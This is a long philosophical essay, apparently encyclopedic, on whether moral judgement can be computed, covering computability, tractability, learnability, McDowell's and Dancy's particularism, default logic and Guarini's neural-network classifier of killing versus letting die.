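# Whether ethics can be computed, and why a theory of computational ethics may be worth building even if it cannot be in general

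## What it would mean to compute ethics

Computational ethics is the attempt to state moral questions as problems with defined inputs and outputs, and to study which of them a procedure can solve and how much computation that takes. For example, the input might be a description of a patient, a family and a secret, and the output would be a verdict on whether to reveal the secret. The field takes its questions from moral philosophy and its standards for an answer from the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do. Most of the argument is about a very ambitious version of the project, a single procedure that answers every moral question correctly, and about how much of the project remains if no such procedure exists.

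The hope of computing ethics is much older than computers. In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a symbolic language so exact that two people could settle any dispute, including a moral one, by calculation. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham proposed scoring the pleasures and pains an act produces by their intensity, duration, certainty and so on, adding them up over everyone affected, and comparing the totals. He did not expect anyone to do this before every act. In his 1951 paper "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics", John Rawls starts from the considered judgements of competent people and looks for principles that would account for them. Despite the paper's title, this is not a mechanical procedure, because its first step relies on good judgement.

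### Algorithms and Turing machines

Leibniz and Bentham had no exact account of what calculating is. Logicians supplied one in 1936, starting from the informal idea of an "effective method", which is what most people now mean by an algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions. Followed without error, it produces the result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil. It requires "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" from that person. The last condition is the problem for ethics, because many philosophers think moral judgement needs insight.

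Alan Turing made the idea precise by describing an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules. For a given state and scanned symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to print, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the example of a machine that adds 3 and 4. A number *n* is written as a row of *n* + 1 ones, so the tape starts with four ones, a zero, and five ones. The machine erases the leftmost one, moves right to the zero, and replaces it with a one. Then it returns to the left end, erases another one, and stops. This leaves eight ones, which represent 7. The table needs only four working states, and none of its rules refers to numbers or addition.

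According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Alonzo Church arrived at the same class of functions in the same year as Turing by a different route, and later analyses have also arrived at it, which is a large part of why logicians accept the thesis. The thesis lets mathematicians prove that no procedure exists for a task, rather than only report that nobody has found one. Such a proof is strong because Turing gave his machines unlimited tape and time. A proof that a function is computable is weaker for the same reason, since computing the function may still require more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

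The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a human being can do by rote. People often take it to show that everything a brain does is computable, an inference that the philosopher Jack Copeland calls the Church-Turing fallacy. The mistake is easy to make. In The Brains Blog's *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher describes finding it in an encyclopedia entry on artificial intelligence printed under the philosopher's own name. The same mistake is tempting in ethics. Even given the thesis, the fact that humans make moral judgements does not show that a computer could make them too. That conclusion may well be true, but it needs the further premise that human moral judgement is itself a computable process.

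### The general case

Computing ethics in the general case would mean having one procedure that returns the right moral verdict for every situation that can arise. A procedure that works well only for hospital confidentiality, or even for nearly all of everyday life, would not solve the general case. An argument that the general case has no solution therefore does not count against such a procedure.

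Logic offers a precedent for a problem that has no general solution but can be solved in narrower cases. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which is to find a method that determines whether any given formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") is provable. They expected such a method to be found, but in 1936 Church and Turing showed that there is none. Some parts of first-order logic can still be decided. Truth tables determine whether any propositional formula is provable by checking each combination of true and false. Leopold Löwenheim had also shown in 1915 that the part of first-order logic with only one-place predicates ("is mortal", but not "is the mother of") is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the right yes or no. Ethics may not divide up this way, but showing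 that it cannot be computed in general would not rule out computing parts of it.

### Five claims in one

Someone who says that ethics can or can't be computed may have any of five claims in mind: that moral verdicts are codifiable, that they are computable, that they are tractable, that they can be learned from examples, and that there is a determinate verdict to compute. One case can largely distinguish these claims, though some depend on others. *Computational ethics*, a 2022 review by Awad, Levine and colleagues, predicts that a shortage of human caregivers will lead to more robotic ones, and that these robots will face moral trade-offs. Suppose a care robot looks after a seriously ill old man who has asked it to tell nobody about his illness. His daughter asks how he is. Should the robot tell her?

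Verdicts are codifiable if a finite set of general rules captures them and anyone can apply the rules without further judgement. Applying the rule "Keep a patient's secret unless silence endangers someone else" takes judgement about what counts as danger. Perhaps every rule of this kind has exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions, without end. Even then, a neural network trained on the decisions of experienced nurses might quickly give the right verdict each time. The network's program is also a finite set of instructions, so if any program counts as a set of rules, whatever is computable is codifiable. But people who argue about codifiability usually mean rules in general moral terms, such as consent and harm, that a person could state and follow, which a few million numerical weights are not. John McDowell attacks codifiability in this sense when he argues that no set of rules captures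 what a virtuous person knows.

Verdicts are computable if some algorithm returns the right one for every input. This can fail even when the rule is clear. Imagine that the daughter sends software to collect her father's records, and that the correct rule is to release the diagnosis only if the software will never pass it on. The software either will pass it on or it won't, but no algorithm can determine which for every possible program. This follows from Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops (the halting problem). The robot might learn the rule from examples and still be unable to apply it in every case. Tractability fails too, since it requires a fast algorithm.

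A problem is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Suppose the old man changes his mind and lets the robot choose whom to tell among sixty relatives and friends, some of whom will quarrel if they both know. The rule is simply to pick the group with the greatest benefit after subtracting the harm from quarrels. Barring ties, there is one best group, and the robot might learn from past examples how much harm each quarrel does. An algorithm exists as well, since the robot can check every group, but there are 2<sup>60</sup> groups, and checking a billion per second would take more than 36 years. Cleverer methods are much faster on many lists of this kind, but no known method is fast on all of them. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) introduces the same difficulty with a salad bar where good ingredients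 can taste awful together. Thirty ingredients make over a billion salads, and tasting one per second would take about 34 years.

Suppose the rule is to keep the secret unless the illness is hereditary and the daughter could still get treatment in time. This rule is short and quick to apply. The robot learns from ten thousand example judgements, but by chance none of them involves a hereditary illness, so they fit "always keep the secret" just as well. A nurse could write down the missing clause in a line, but the robot can't find it in the data. Verdicts are learnable only if a manageable number of examples settles what to do in new cases. Here the examples don't settle it, even though everything else about the problem is easy.

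The remaining claim is that there is a determinate verdict. Suppose one well-considered moral code puts the patient's wishes first and another gives the family a stronger claim to know. A program could run either code quickly and could learn either from examples. If nothing makes one of the codes the right one, the robot can work out what each implies, but there is no further fact about which verdict is right. The other four claims then hold only relative to a code. One possible fix is to ask for any acceptable verdict, which is a different problem from finding the right one and often an easier one.

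People confuse these claims, including people who work on the subject. Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008), in *Is Computer Ethics Computable?*, tentatively conclude that no finite set of axioms will capture the ethics of artificial agents, and that it is therefore uncomputable in general. This does not follow, because a subject can lack a finite set of axioms and still be computable. For example, saying in first-order logic that there are infinitely many things requires infinitely many axioms (there are at least two things, at least three, and so on), yet a simple procedure decides every sentence about those things that uses only identity and the logical words. Lanzarone and Gobbo's practical conclusion, that some part of ethics can be computed and that it is worth finding out how large a part, does not depend on this inference.

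### The name, and Marr's three levels

"Computational ethics" has meant several things. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) uses it as another name for machine ethics, the attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) uses it interchangeably with both "machine ethics" and "robot ethics". A narrower usage distinguishes it from both and limits it to the part of AI ethics that deals with embedding moral principles in AI systems. Awad and colleagues use it more broadly, for work that puts both moral theory and the psychology of moral judgement into algorithmic form, partly to engineer better machines and partly to understand people. Their programme is driven by a computational version of reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements about cases until they agree.

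The sense used here is closest to this last one, but with less psychology and engineering and more attention to which problems can be solved and how much computation they require. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly contains a simple version of the question: "What kind of ethics is amenable to computation?"

Awad and colleagues take their model from David Marr, who set out to explain vision as a process that turns one kind of information into another, in enough detail to program it. Marr distinguished three levels of description: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Stenseke applies these levels to ethics. The first covers the problems that moral theories pose, the second covers methods such as logic, probability and learning, and the third is a Turing machine.

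In kidney exchange, an example from Awad and colleagues, much of the moral decision-making happens at the top level. The input is a list of patients and donors and which of them are compatible, and the output is an allocation. The goal of helping as many patients as possible may not determine a single allocation, because several may help equally many patients while helping different ones. Somebody has to choose how to break the tie. Awad and colleagues imagine breaking it by general health, and point out that this could discriminate against poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses besides kidney failure. These decisions come before anyone picks an algorithm (Awad and colleagues suggest integer programming, a standard optimisation technique) or a computer to run it on.

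The levels also help show which one an objection applies to. If a moral question is undecidable, that is a fact about the problem, and no new method or machine will change it. A slow program, however, may only need a better algorithm. Computer scientists widely accept that the numbers of steps two ordinary kinds of computer need differ by at most a fixed power, so switching between them does not make an intractable problem tractable.

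### Kinds of ethical agent, and two ways to build one

Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine designed to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. The nearest examples Moor could offer were Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does. A care robot with "never disclose" wired into it is an implicit agent, while one that weighs an old man's wishes against his daughter's needs would be explicit. Moor allows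 that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. Computational ethics is mainly about explicit agents. Even the general case requires only an explicit agent of unlimited range, and whether that agent must also be conscious is a separate question.

Builders have two broad strategies. In top-down construction, they state moral rules in advance and the machine applies them. Allen and colleagues see two obstacles to this. Philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and some look intractable because an action's consequences continue without limit. In bottom-up construction, the machine learns from example judgements or from experience, somewhat as a child does. Allen and colleagues note that such learning is not very reliable even at producing moral humans.

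Lanzarone and Gobbo call the two strategies "axiomatic" and "situated", and argue that each needs the other. Rules alone cannot settle whether a vague word like "injure" fits the case at hand, and past cases cannot be applied to a new one without some general principle. They illustrate rules with exceptions using a short logic program in which an action is wrong if it causes a bad effect, unless it counts as exceptional. Under this rule, a lie told in answer to a true accusation is wrong, but a lie told to save the life of a falsely accused friend is not. If we add that the first lie also saved a friend's life, it no longer follows that the lie was wrong. Ordinary deductive logic cannot do this, because adding premises never cancels a conclusion that already follows.

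Under the bottom-up strategy, a trained network running on a computer still carries out an algorithm, even if nobody can restate it as moral rules. Learning may therefore help if ethics can't be codified, but it can't solve a problem that no algorithm solves.

Moor wrote a 1995 paper titled "Is Ethics Computable?" and refers back to it in 2007 when asking whether a computer would need an algorithm to do ethics. Moor grants, for the sake of argument, that no algorithm can tell us exactly what to do in every situation. But people still act ethically by some procedure, and Moor asks why a robot couldn't have a similar one. As it stands, this reply needs the premise missing from the Church-Turing fallacy, that whatever people do when they judge well is computable, because otherwise no program will copy it.

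Moor's other, better reply is that computers can often find an acceptable answer where no algorithm finds the best one, and that robots, like people, can be competent without being perfect. Such a method is still an algorithm, but for an easier problem. Moor would judge a machine that used one by comparing its decisions with human ones, or by asking it for justifications and assessing them, and would expect it to do well in some situations and badly in others. Moor's example is distributing aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, where the human effort was incompetent and a machine that did well enough in that one setting would have been worth having.

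## Whether moral knowledge can be written down as rules

Moor assumes that people who act ethically follow some procedure. Many philosophers who draw on Aristotle doubt this, at least if following a procedure means applying rules. Their best-known argument comes from McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). Critics of moral machines still start from it, as Ball, Helliwell and Rossi do in *Can Machines Act Ethically?* (2025).

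### McDowell's argument

McDowell begins with the idea that virtue is a form of knowledge. A kind person can reliably tell when a situation calls for kindness. We naturally expect to be able to put what such a person knows into a general statement. A nurse, for example, may know that one should keep a patient's secret unless silence endangers someone else. If she also knows that silence endangers nobody in this case, she can deduce that she should keep the secret. If all of a good person's decisions worked like this, we could write her general knowledge down as a list of rules and leave the deducing to a machine.

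McDowell thinks there is no such list. The argument takes up less than a page:

1. The best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part, as Aristotle said.
2. However carefully people turn their moral outlook into a code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes them as wrong.
3. They need not have changed their minds in such cases. The code may never have matched what they thought.
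4. So no code captures a reasonably adult moral outlook.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The first could be true just because the generalisations people use are short. "Lying is wrong" has exceptions, but a longer rule that listed them might have none. According to the second premise, the longer rule will also fail, as will every rule that replaces it. McDowell doesn't derive this from anything more basic. He thinks anyone without a prejudice in favour of rules would expect it, and the evidence for it is that people who try to write moral codes keep finding exceptions. This is decent evidence about codes short enough for a person to write, but much weaker evidence about codes a million times longer.

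Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, objects that McDowell gives no general reason to doubt that principles are adequate. Perhaps nobody can sum up a picture of the good life in principles, but morality may only set limits on how people pursue their lives, and principles might well state those limits. Wallace adds that nobody has to apply principles mechanically. A principle can require you to be helpful and leave you to work out, with judgement and imagination, what would really help. This is a good defence of principles, but it gives little help to anyone who wants to compute ethics. Principles that work only when applied by someone with good judgement aren't a code in the relevant sense, and a machine would have to get that judgement from somewhere else.

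McDowell thinks that a good person just sees which fact matters most in a situation, and that rules leave this out. Suppose you miss a pleasant party to comfort a friend. Your concern for your friends and the fact that this one is in trouble explain what you did. But they would explain it equally well if you ought to have been somewhere else that evening, so they don't show why the friend's trouble was the right fact to act on. A ranking of concerns would show this, and a program could easily store one, but McDowell thinks no ranking drawn up in advance suits every situation. Once a good person sees which fact matters most, the other facts may stop counting altogether. To a brave person who sees that a danger must be faced, the danger is not even a weak reason to run away.

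### Adding two

If no rule connects a person's moral judgements, it is unclear what makes them consistent, or what makes the latest one correct and not just a reaction she happened to have. McDowell replies that rules don't guarantee this even in arithmetic. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. A man who has learned to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008. When he is told this is wrong, he can't see why, because he thinks he is continuing in the same way.

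Nothing the pupil did before 1000 distinguishes him from someone who understood the instruction. He may even have said "I'm adding 2 each time", meaning 2 up to 1000 and 4 afterwards. A second rule explaining the first might not help, since he could misunderstand that one too. McDowell argues that supposing a normal pupil has a mental mechanism that already contains the whole series gives us no more reason to expect 1002 from him. Our only evidence for the mechanism is a finite stretch of behaviour, which fits other continuations just as well.

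McDowell thinks we are right to be confident in our pupils, but that this confidence rests on the many reactions human beings share, including a sense of what is similar to what. Wittgenstein calls this background a "form of life". If arithmetic can depend on it and still be rational, so can moral judgement, and the lack of a rule doesn't show that there is no correct answer.

The number series example therefore helps answer one objection to McDowell's conclusion, but it can't establish the conclusion itself. The series does have a code, "add 2", and McDowell accepts that we can state it. He also accepts that mathematics has no hard cases, meaning disagreements over whether a concept applies that no argument resolves. The claim that ethics has no code still depends on the premise that every code gets some cases wrong.

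### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy is the most radical of the moral particularists, philosophers who deny that morality depends on general principles. W. D. Ross had already rejected exceptionless rules about what to do overall, but he thought that some features always count in the same direction. For Ross, a promise to do something always counts in favour of doing it, even when something else matters more. Dancy, however, thinks that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count against it in another, or not count at all, a view called holism about reasons.

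The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this with a funny remark. That a remark is funny is often a reason to make it. But if the remark is also offensive, its humor may be no reason to make it, and in some company may be a reason not to. *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, a post on Peter Levine's website, gives a more practical example. You should usually return what you borrow, but returning it is wrong if you learn that the lender stole it.

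One reply is to include the context in the reason. Perhaps your full reason was that you borrowed the thing from someone entitled to have it back, and this always counts the same way. But reasons described so fully get very long, and the same one may rarely occur twice.

A better reply accepts holism and denies that it rules out principles. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, call the argument from holism to particularism unsound or question-begging. A feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, and still follow a rule. They argue that Kant's ethics already works this way, since the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". This may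 matter to a philosopher who wants principles to explain why acts are right, but it matters less for computation, because a program gives the same outputs whether or not the regularity it relies on is accidental. An accidental regularity would be harder to find, though, because its holding in the cases we know gives us little reason to expect it to hold in the next one.

Default logic makes the generalist reply precise. A default is a rule that applies unless something blocks it. In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty treats reasons as defaults and applies the resulting logic to Dancy's argument. Three rules are enough to give the flavour:

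- If you borrowed something, return it to the lender.
- If the lender stole it, cancel the first rule and return it to the owner.
- If the owner has since let the lender keep it, cancel the second rule.

Suppose you borrowed a bicycle from a neighbour. If you know nothing else, you should return it to him. If you then learn that he stole it, having borrowed it from him is no longer a reason to give it back to him. If you learn that the owner later gave it to him, it is a reason again. The significance of borrowing has changed twice, as holism allows, but the rules have stayed the same. The cancelled rule no longer counts at all, much as the danger doesn't count for McDowell's brave person, so a formal system can represent that too. Lanzarone and Gobbo's program about lying uses the same kind of reasoning.

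Particularists can answer that the rules work here because the story stops after three steps. Richard Holton, for instance, accepts that there is a principle behind every moral truth but thinks no finite set of principles covers them all. Mark Lance and Margaret Little point out that an exception can be hard to specify. The usual objection to lying doesn't apply in a game where deception is part of the fun, and a default for such cases would have to define which games these are. But particularists also need something like defaults. McKeever and Ridge note that particularism suggests an enormous range of considerations can be reasons, which makes it hard to see how anyone knows which ones to look for. Dancy's solution is that some features have a default status, so that pain is bad unless something explains why it isn't. That is close to Horty's picture, and the remaining dispute is whether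 the list of defaults and exceptions ever ends.

### Features that never recur

Another argument is that some morally relevant features occur only once, while a rule has to refer to features that can recur, or it would apply to only one case. Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, takes this argument from Martha Nussbaum and Stuart Hampshire. Nussbaum gives the example of good friends, who respond to each other partly because of a history that nobody else shares. She holds that no universal principle could capture how they should treat each other given that history. Hampshire claims more broadly that no situation can be fully described in general terms.

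This fits awkwardly with holism because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a feature has to recur before it can count differently on different occasions. Someone could still hold that some relevant features count for an action in one case and against it in another, and that others never recur, but these would be separate obstacles to writing rules.

Uniqueness alone does little to stop a rule from covering a case. An adding machine can correctly add two numbers that nobody has added before, because its rule uses something that every pair of numbers has. Likewise, a rule about loyalty can refer to whatever history two friends share. Such a rule need not treat the friend as replaceable, since a stranger with the same character would not have the same history. For Nussbaum's argument to work, the history must also matter in a way that doesn't depend on anything general about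 it. That is a much stronger claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the widely held view that two situations can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way.

Graff uses these ideas to argue that machines that apply moral rules programmed in advance lack moral sensitivity, the practised ability to see which features of a situation matter morally, and how. Their rules prescribe an action whenever certain types of feature are present. Graff imagines a care robot that reminds an old man to take his medicine. One of its rules might be to alert his family if he refuses and the refusal raises his risk of a fatal disease. But whether it should alert them depends on how clearly he can think and whether his family is overbearing, among other things. The programmer could add the condition that the family is appropriately concerned, but then the robot would need rules for recognising appropriate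 concern, which people show through tone of voice, frequency of visits and countless other kinds of behaviour.

This is a serious problem for anyone writing the rules by hand. Graff presents it as a limit on computation, arguing that "any computable rule-set" mentions a limited number of types of feature and so will probably miss some that matter. The premise is correct, because a program is finite, but a limited number of types can distinguish a very large number of situations. Twenty yes-or-no features give over a million combinations, and a rule that can be applied repeatedly, like "Add 2", covers infinitely many inputs. McKeever and Ridge similarly argue that a speaker may simply "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar follows rules. The robot will fail only if it needs distinctions that no combination of its features can express, and the example doesn't show that it needs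 any.

Graff considers the objection that people also miss things. Graff replies that we can correct people by drawing their attention to what they overlooked, whereas correcting a rule-based machine means adding a rule, which fixes one shortcoming without improving the machine's general sensitivity. This is true of a long list of unconnected rules, but less true if the rules share concepts. For example, a programmer who improves the robot's test for an overbearing family changes every decision that uses the test.

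Graff allows for rule-based machines in some limited domains. Graff's argument also doesn't require particularism, because one can think that principles are useful, or even indispensable, and that using them well still takes a skill that no set of principles describes.

### From uncodifiable to uncomputable

Suppose McDowell is right that no set of rules captures a good person's moral outlook. To conclude that no machine could reproduce her verdicts, we must also assume that whatever cannot be written down as rules cannot be computed.

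The rule-following argument can't show that ethics is uncomputable. It applies to "Add 2" as much as to kindness, and "Add 2" is clearly a computable function. A calculator prints 1002 after 1000 even if, as a critic might say, nothing in the calculator makes that output correct and correctness comes from the people who use it. Computing ethics in general likewise requires only outputs that are correct by our standards. McDowell himself allows that a physiological mechanism could give us good scientific grounds for predicting what someone will write next. He denies that it would explain what it is for the person to see 1002 as going on in the same way, which is a question about understanding.

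McDowell's claim that every code fails in some cases supports the further premise only if it covers every possible program. The claim is plausible for rules in general moral terms, but that version doesn't cover a billion-line program that no one can follow. Extending the claim to all programs would rule out computing ethics, but only by assuming that it can't be done. Experience with commandments and hospital guidelines is not enough to support that assumption.

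Particularists have in effect accepted that a true generalisation can be too unwieldy to be a principle. If two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way, then in theory one could describe every possible kind of act in non-moral terms and attach the right verdict to each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, particularists and their opponents both refuse to call such a list a principle, because it is a huge string of alternatives, full of irrelevant detail, that explains nothing. It is fair to require a principle to be short, relevant and explanatory, but a program doesn't have to be any of these.

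We can prove that a program for moral verdicts exists if a description of at most *n* characters, in an alphabet of *k* symbols, always includes everything that bears on the verdict, and if each description has one right verdict. When *k* is at least 2, there are fewer than *k*<sup>*n*+1</sup> descriptions, so a table can list each one with its verdict. A program that looks up descriptions in this table will always give the right answer, even if no principle connects the verdicts. Ten yes-or-no features need a table of 1,024 rows. Descriptions of up to 3,000 characters, about a page of text, need roughly 10<sup>6000</sup> rows if the alphabet has a hundred symbols. Nobody could build that table, but computability in Turing's sense doesn't depend on the program's size.

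An objection in principle could use Hampshire's claim to deny that descriptions of limited length are enough. But this objection is hard to combine with McDowell's view that a virtuous person can find the right answer whenever a situation has one. She has only her senses and memory to rely on. If these have limited precision, they can put her in only finitely many distinguishable states over a human lifetime. The table could list those states instead of written descriptions. This argument doesn't repeat the Church-Turing fallacy, because it doesn't depend on how she gets from what she notices to her verdict. A critic could insist that human perception is infinitely precise, but that is a claim about physiology, and nothing in the case against moral rules supports it.

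If descriptions can be of any finite length, there are infinitely many of them and the table argument no longer works. Some questions about infinitely many inputs have no algorithm, but that has to be proved for each question, and the lack of a moral code doesn't prove it for ethics. Particularists come closest to claiming that ethics has no algorithm in a thesis Selim Berker attributes to them, that no finite expression gives the function from all the reasons in a situation to the verdict. Taken literally, the thesis implies that moral verdicts are uncomputable, because every program is a finite expression. Berker argues that particularists who accept it can no longer explain what it means for a reason to count in favour of something. Particularists may mean only that no finite set of *principles* expresses the function, in which case a program still might.

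The table argument proves very little about what we can achieve. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, but this doesn't help us find out which one does. Similarly, only someone who already knew every verdict could fill in the moral table. The remaining worry from the argument from uncodifiability is therefore about finding the program. Without principles, it is unclear how we could get from the cases we have judged to the ones we haven't.

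### Learning from a few examples

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) describes how our moral judgement changes in a simple case. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge that this was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and decide that it was right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and decide again that it was wrong. At each step, our judgement depends on information that we could state without using any moral words.

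Their argument against particularism starts from how we learn to judge acts right or wrong. A child hears people call a limited number of acts right or wrong and then applies the words to new acts, mostly as others do. If right acts had nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms, the child couldn't use those examples to judge the next case. So there must be a pattern that a learner with a finite mind can pick up. Within that pattern, the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, as the broken promise does, so the argument is compatible with holism.

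If this argument works, it helps the case for computing ethics more than the case for a moral code. People may pick up the moral pattern the way they recognise a face, without being able to say how. But to conclude that a computer could pick it up too, we must again assume that what people do is computable.

Particularists have several answers. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) agrees that learning from examples requires similarities between them, but argues that one can accept the kind of similarity required without believing in general principles. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, compare the problem to classifying tin openers. All tin openers are physical objects, but physics has no concept of purpose, so it can't explain why they belong together. Kind acts might similarly have nothing in common except that they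 are kind. McDowell thinks a hidden formula would make learning more mysterious, because the pupil would have to guess the whole formula from a handful of examples. He finds it simpler to say that people who share a form of life can learn to notice new similarities.

The tin-opener analogy shows that a real category can look like a jumble when described in a lower-level vocabulary. It doesn't rule out an algorithm that identifies the category's members. Given a complete physical description of an object, a large enough simulation could test whether a person could open a tin with it. The program would not refer to purposes or look like a definition of "tin opener", but it could still classify objects correctly.

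McKeever and Ridge have a more demanding version of the pattern argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that a person of practical wisdom can reliably reach the right verdict across the full range of new situations, and that this is possible only if there are finitely many kinds of reason and finitely many things that switch them on or off in regular ways. If so, ethics could be codified, even if nobody had yet done it. Leibowitz disagrees in *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014), and explains how someone can know that a particular act is right without appealing to principles of this kind. On Leibowitz's view, moral wisdom is a skill that works in a wide range of situations but can fail in utterly new ones. This defends particularism by expecting less of the wise person. It also means that a machine could be as good a moral judge as the wisest human without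 solving the general case, since the wisest human hasn't solved it.

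## Whether learning from examples gets round the lack of rules

If people can learn moral judgement from examples rather than rules, a machine might too, and nobody would have to write down the rules that McDowell thinks don't exist. Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how such learning works. The essay *Rules* also draws on neural networks to explain how people store moral knowledge and use it in real time.

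### A network for killing and letting die

Programmers can train a neural network as a moral classifier, a program that sorts situations into moral categories, without entering a moral rule at any stage. They turn each situation into a row of numbers and attach a label, such as "permissible" or "impermissible". The network multiplies the numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes them through further layers to produce an output. At first the outputs are little better than guesses. A training algorithm compares each output with its label and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the programmers fix the weights and test the network on cases outside the training set.

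The philosopher Marcello Guarini built a small network of this kind, with 57 units, and used it to examine Dancy's suggestion. In every case it judges, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. The cases differ in motive and consequence, with six possible motives and eight possible consequences, including revenge, self-defence and saving many innocent people. Eight units receive the input, 24 process it, another 24 keep a copy of the last result, and one outputs the verdict. The network receives a case one phrase at a time ("Jill", "kills", "Jack" and so on), and the copy lets earlier phrases affect how it processes later ones. An output of 1 means permissible and −1 means impermissible.

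Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Some versions could not learn when the only target was the verdict on the complete case. Training worked much better when the network also had a target for each part of a case as it came in.

Some of the cases resemble a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini labelled it permissible to let someone die to free yourself from a burden like this, but impermissible to kill for the same purpose. After training on just four cases of each type, the network classified all 33 test cases of letting die as permissible and all 33 test cases of killing as impermissible. Guarini gives no overall error rate for the 267 test cases, but the network had clearly extended a pattern to cases outside its training set.

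The network had also learned to group similar cases, although its training labels contained no information about similarity. The values of its 24 processing units place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, where similar cases lie close together. The permissible and impermissible cases ended up largely on opposite sides of this space. One case of killing to escape an imposed burden was an exception. The network's output for it was "impermissible", but the case lay closer to the permissible group on a measure that allows for how widely each group is spread. Guarini's explanation is that freedom from the burden outweighs the killing in the first set of weights, while the killing outweighs the freedom in the second. People can similarly judge two cases differently and still feel that they are alike.

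### Whether the network has principles after all

Dancy hoped that networks would show how to learn morality without general standards of any kind. Guarini thinks this network has some. Given only "Jack kills Jill", which was not in its training cases, it returns "impermissible". Given a meaningless input in place of the verb, and freedom from an imposed burden as the result, it returns "permissible". The simplest explanation is that, at least in this network, killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts in favour. Guarini calls these contributory standards. They fix whether a feature counts for or against an act, but how much it counts can vary from case to case.

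Although this is good evidence about the network, it is weak evidence about morality because a person chose the labels. Anyone who labels 59 simple cases by weighing the good features against the bad will put this pattern into the data. The network also received cases already described in morally relevant terms, and Graff thinks that picking out those terms is most of the work.

Guarini has a more general argument that doesn't depend on the labels. If features have no tendency to count for an act rather than against it, then what killing contributed in one case is no guide to what it contributes in the next. A learner would have to store every verdict separately, like the table in the last section, and would have nothing to apply to a new case. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer 2020) describes the same difficulty in building a particularist machine, which must either train on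 every possible case, which is impossible, or extrapolate without generalisations, which is very hard.

Dancy avoids this by giving some features a default status, but Guarini argues that other features cancel that status less often than particularists suppose. In one example, a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave with many people trapped behind him. In the first version, they can get out only by killing him. In the second, they can get out by wounding him badly, and in the third they just have to ask him to try a bit harder. The first version is more like the second than the third. This is easier to explain if the killing and the wounding still count against the act but are outweighed. It would be hard to explain if saving everyone stopped the killing from counting at all, as McDowell thinks a danger stops counting for a brave person.

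A network could have standards like these even if no person could state them. An earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (Guarini 2010), calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to use in conscious reasoning. A standard that filled one volume of an encyclopaedia would probably not be surveyable. But computers at the time ran the Debian operating system without difficulty, and its more than 200 million lines of code would fill about a thousand volumes. If the moral pattern is that long, particularists are right that nobody can write a usable moral code, but a machine might still learn the pattern.

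Guarini's network has no way to handle a new concept. The descriptions "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" have no features in common, but someone who learns what autonomy is may suddenly see that both acts violate it. The network would have to train again on new descriptions of its old cases to make the same connection. Guarini doubts that people learn this way, since they can change so quickly.

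### Many ways to continue

Graff accepts that neural networks avoid the main problem with hand-written rules, because they can extract features that no programmer listed. The objection is that a set of labelled moral cases, like the number series that the pupil continued with 1004 after 1000, can be continued in indefinitely many ways. Graff follows Wittgenstein and the philosopher Stanley Cavell in thinking that people mostly continue such examples in the same way because they share a form of life.

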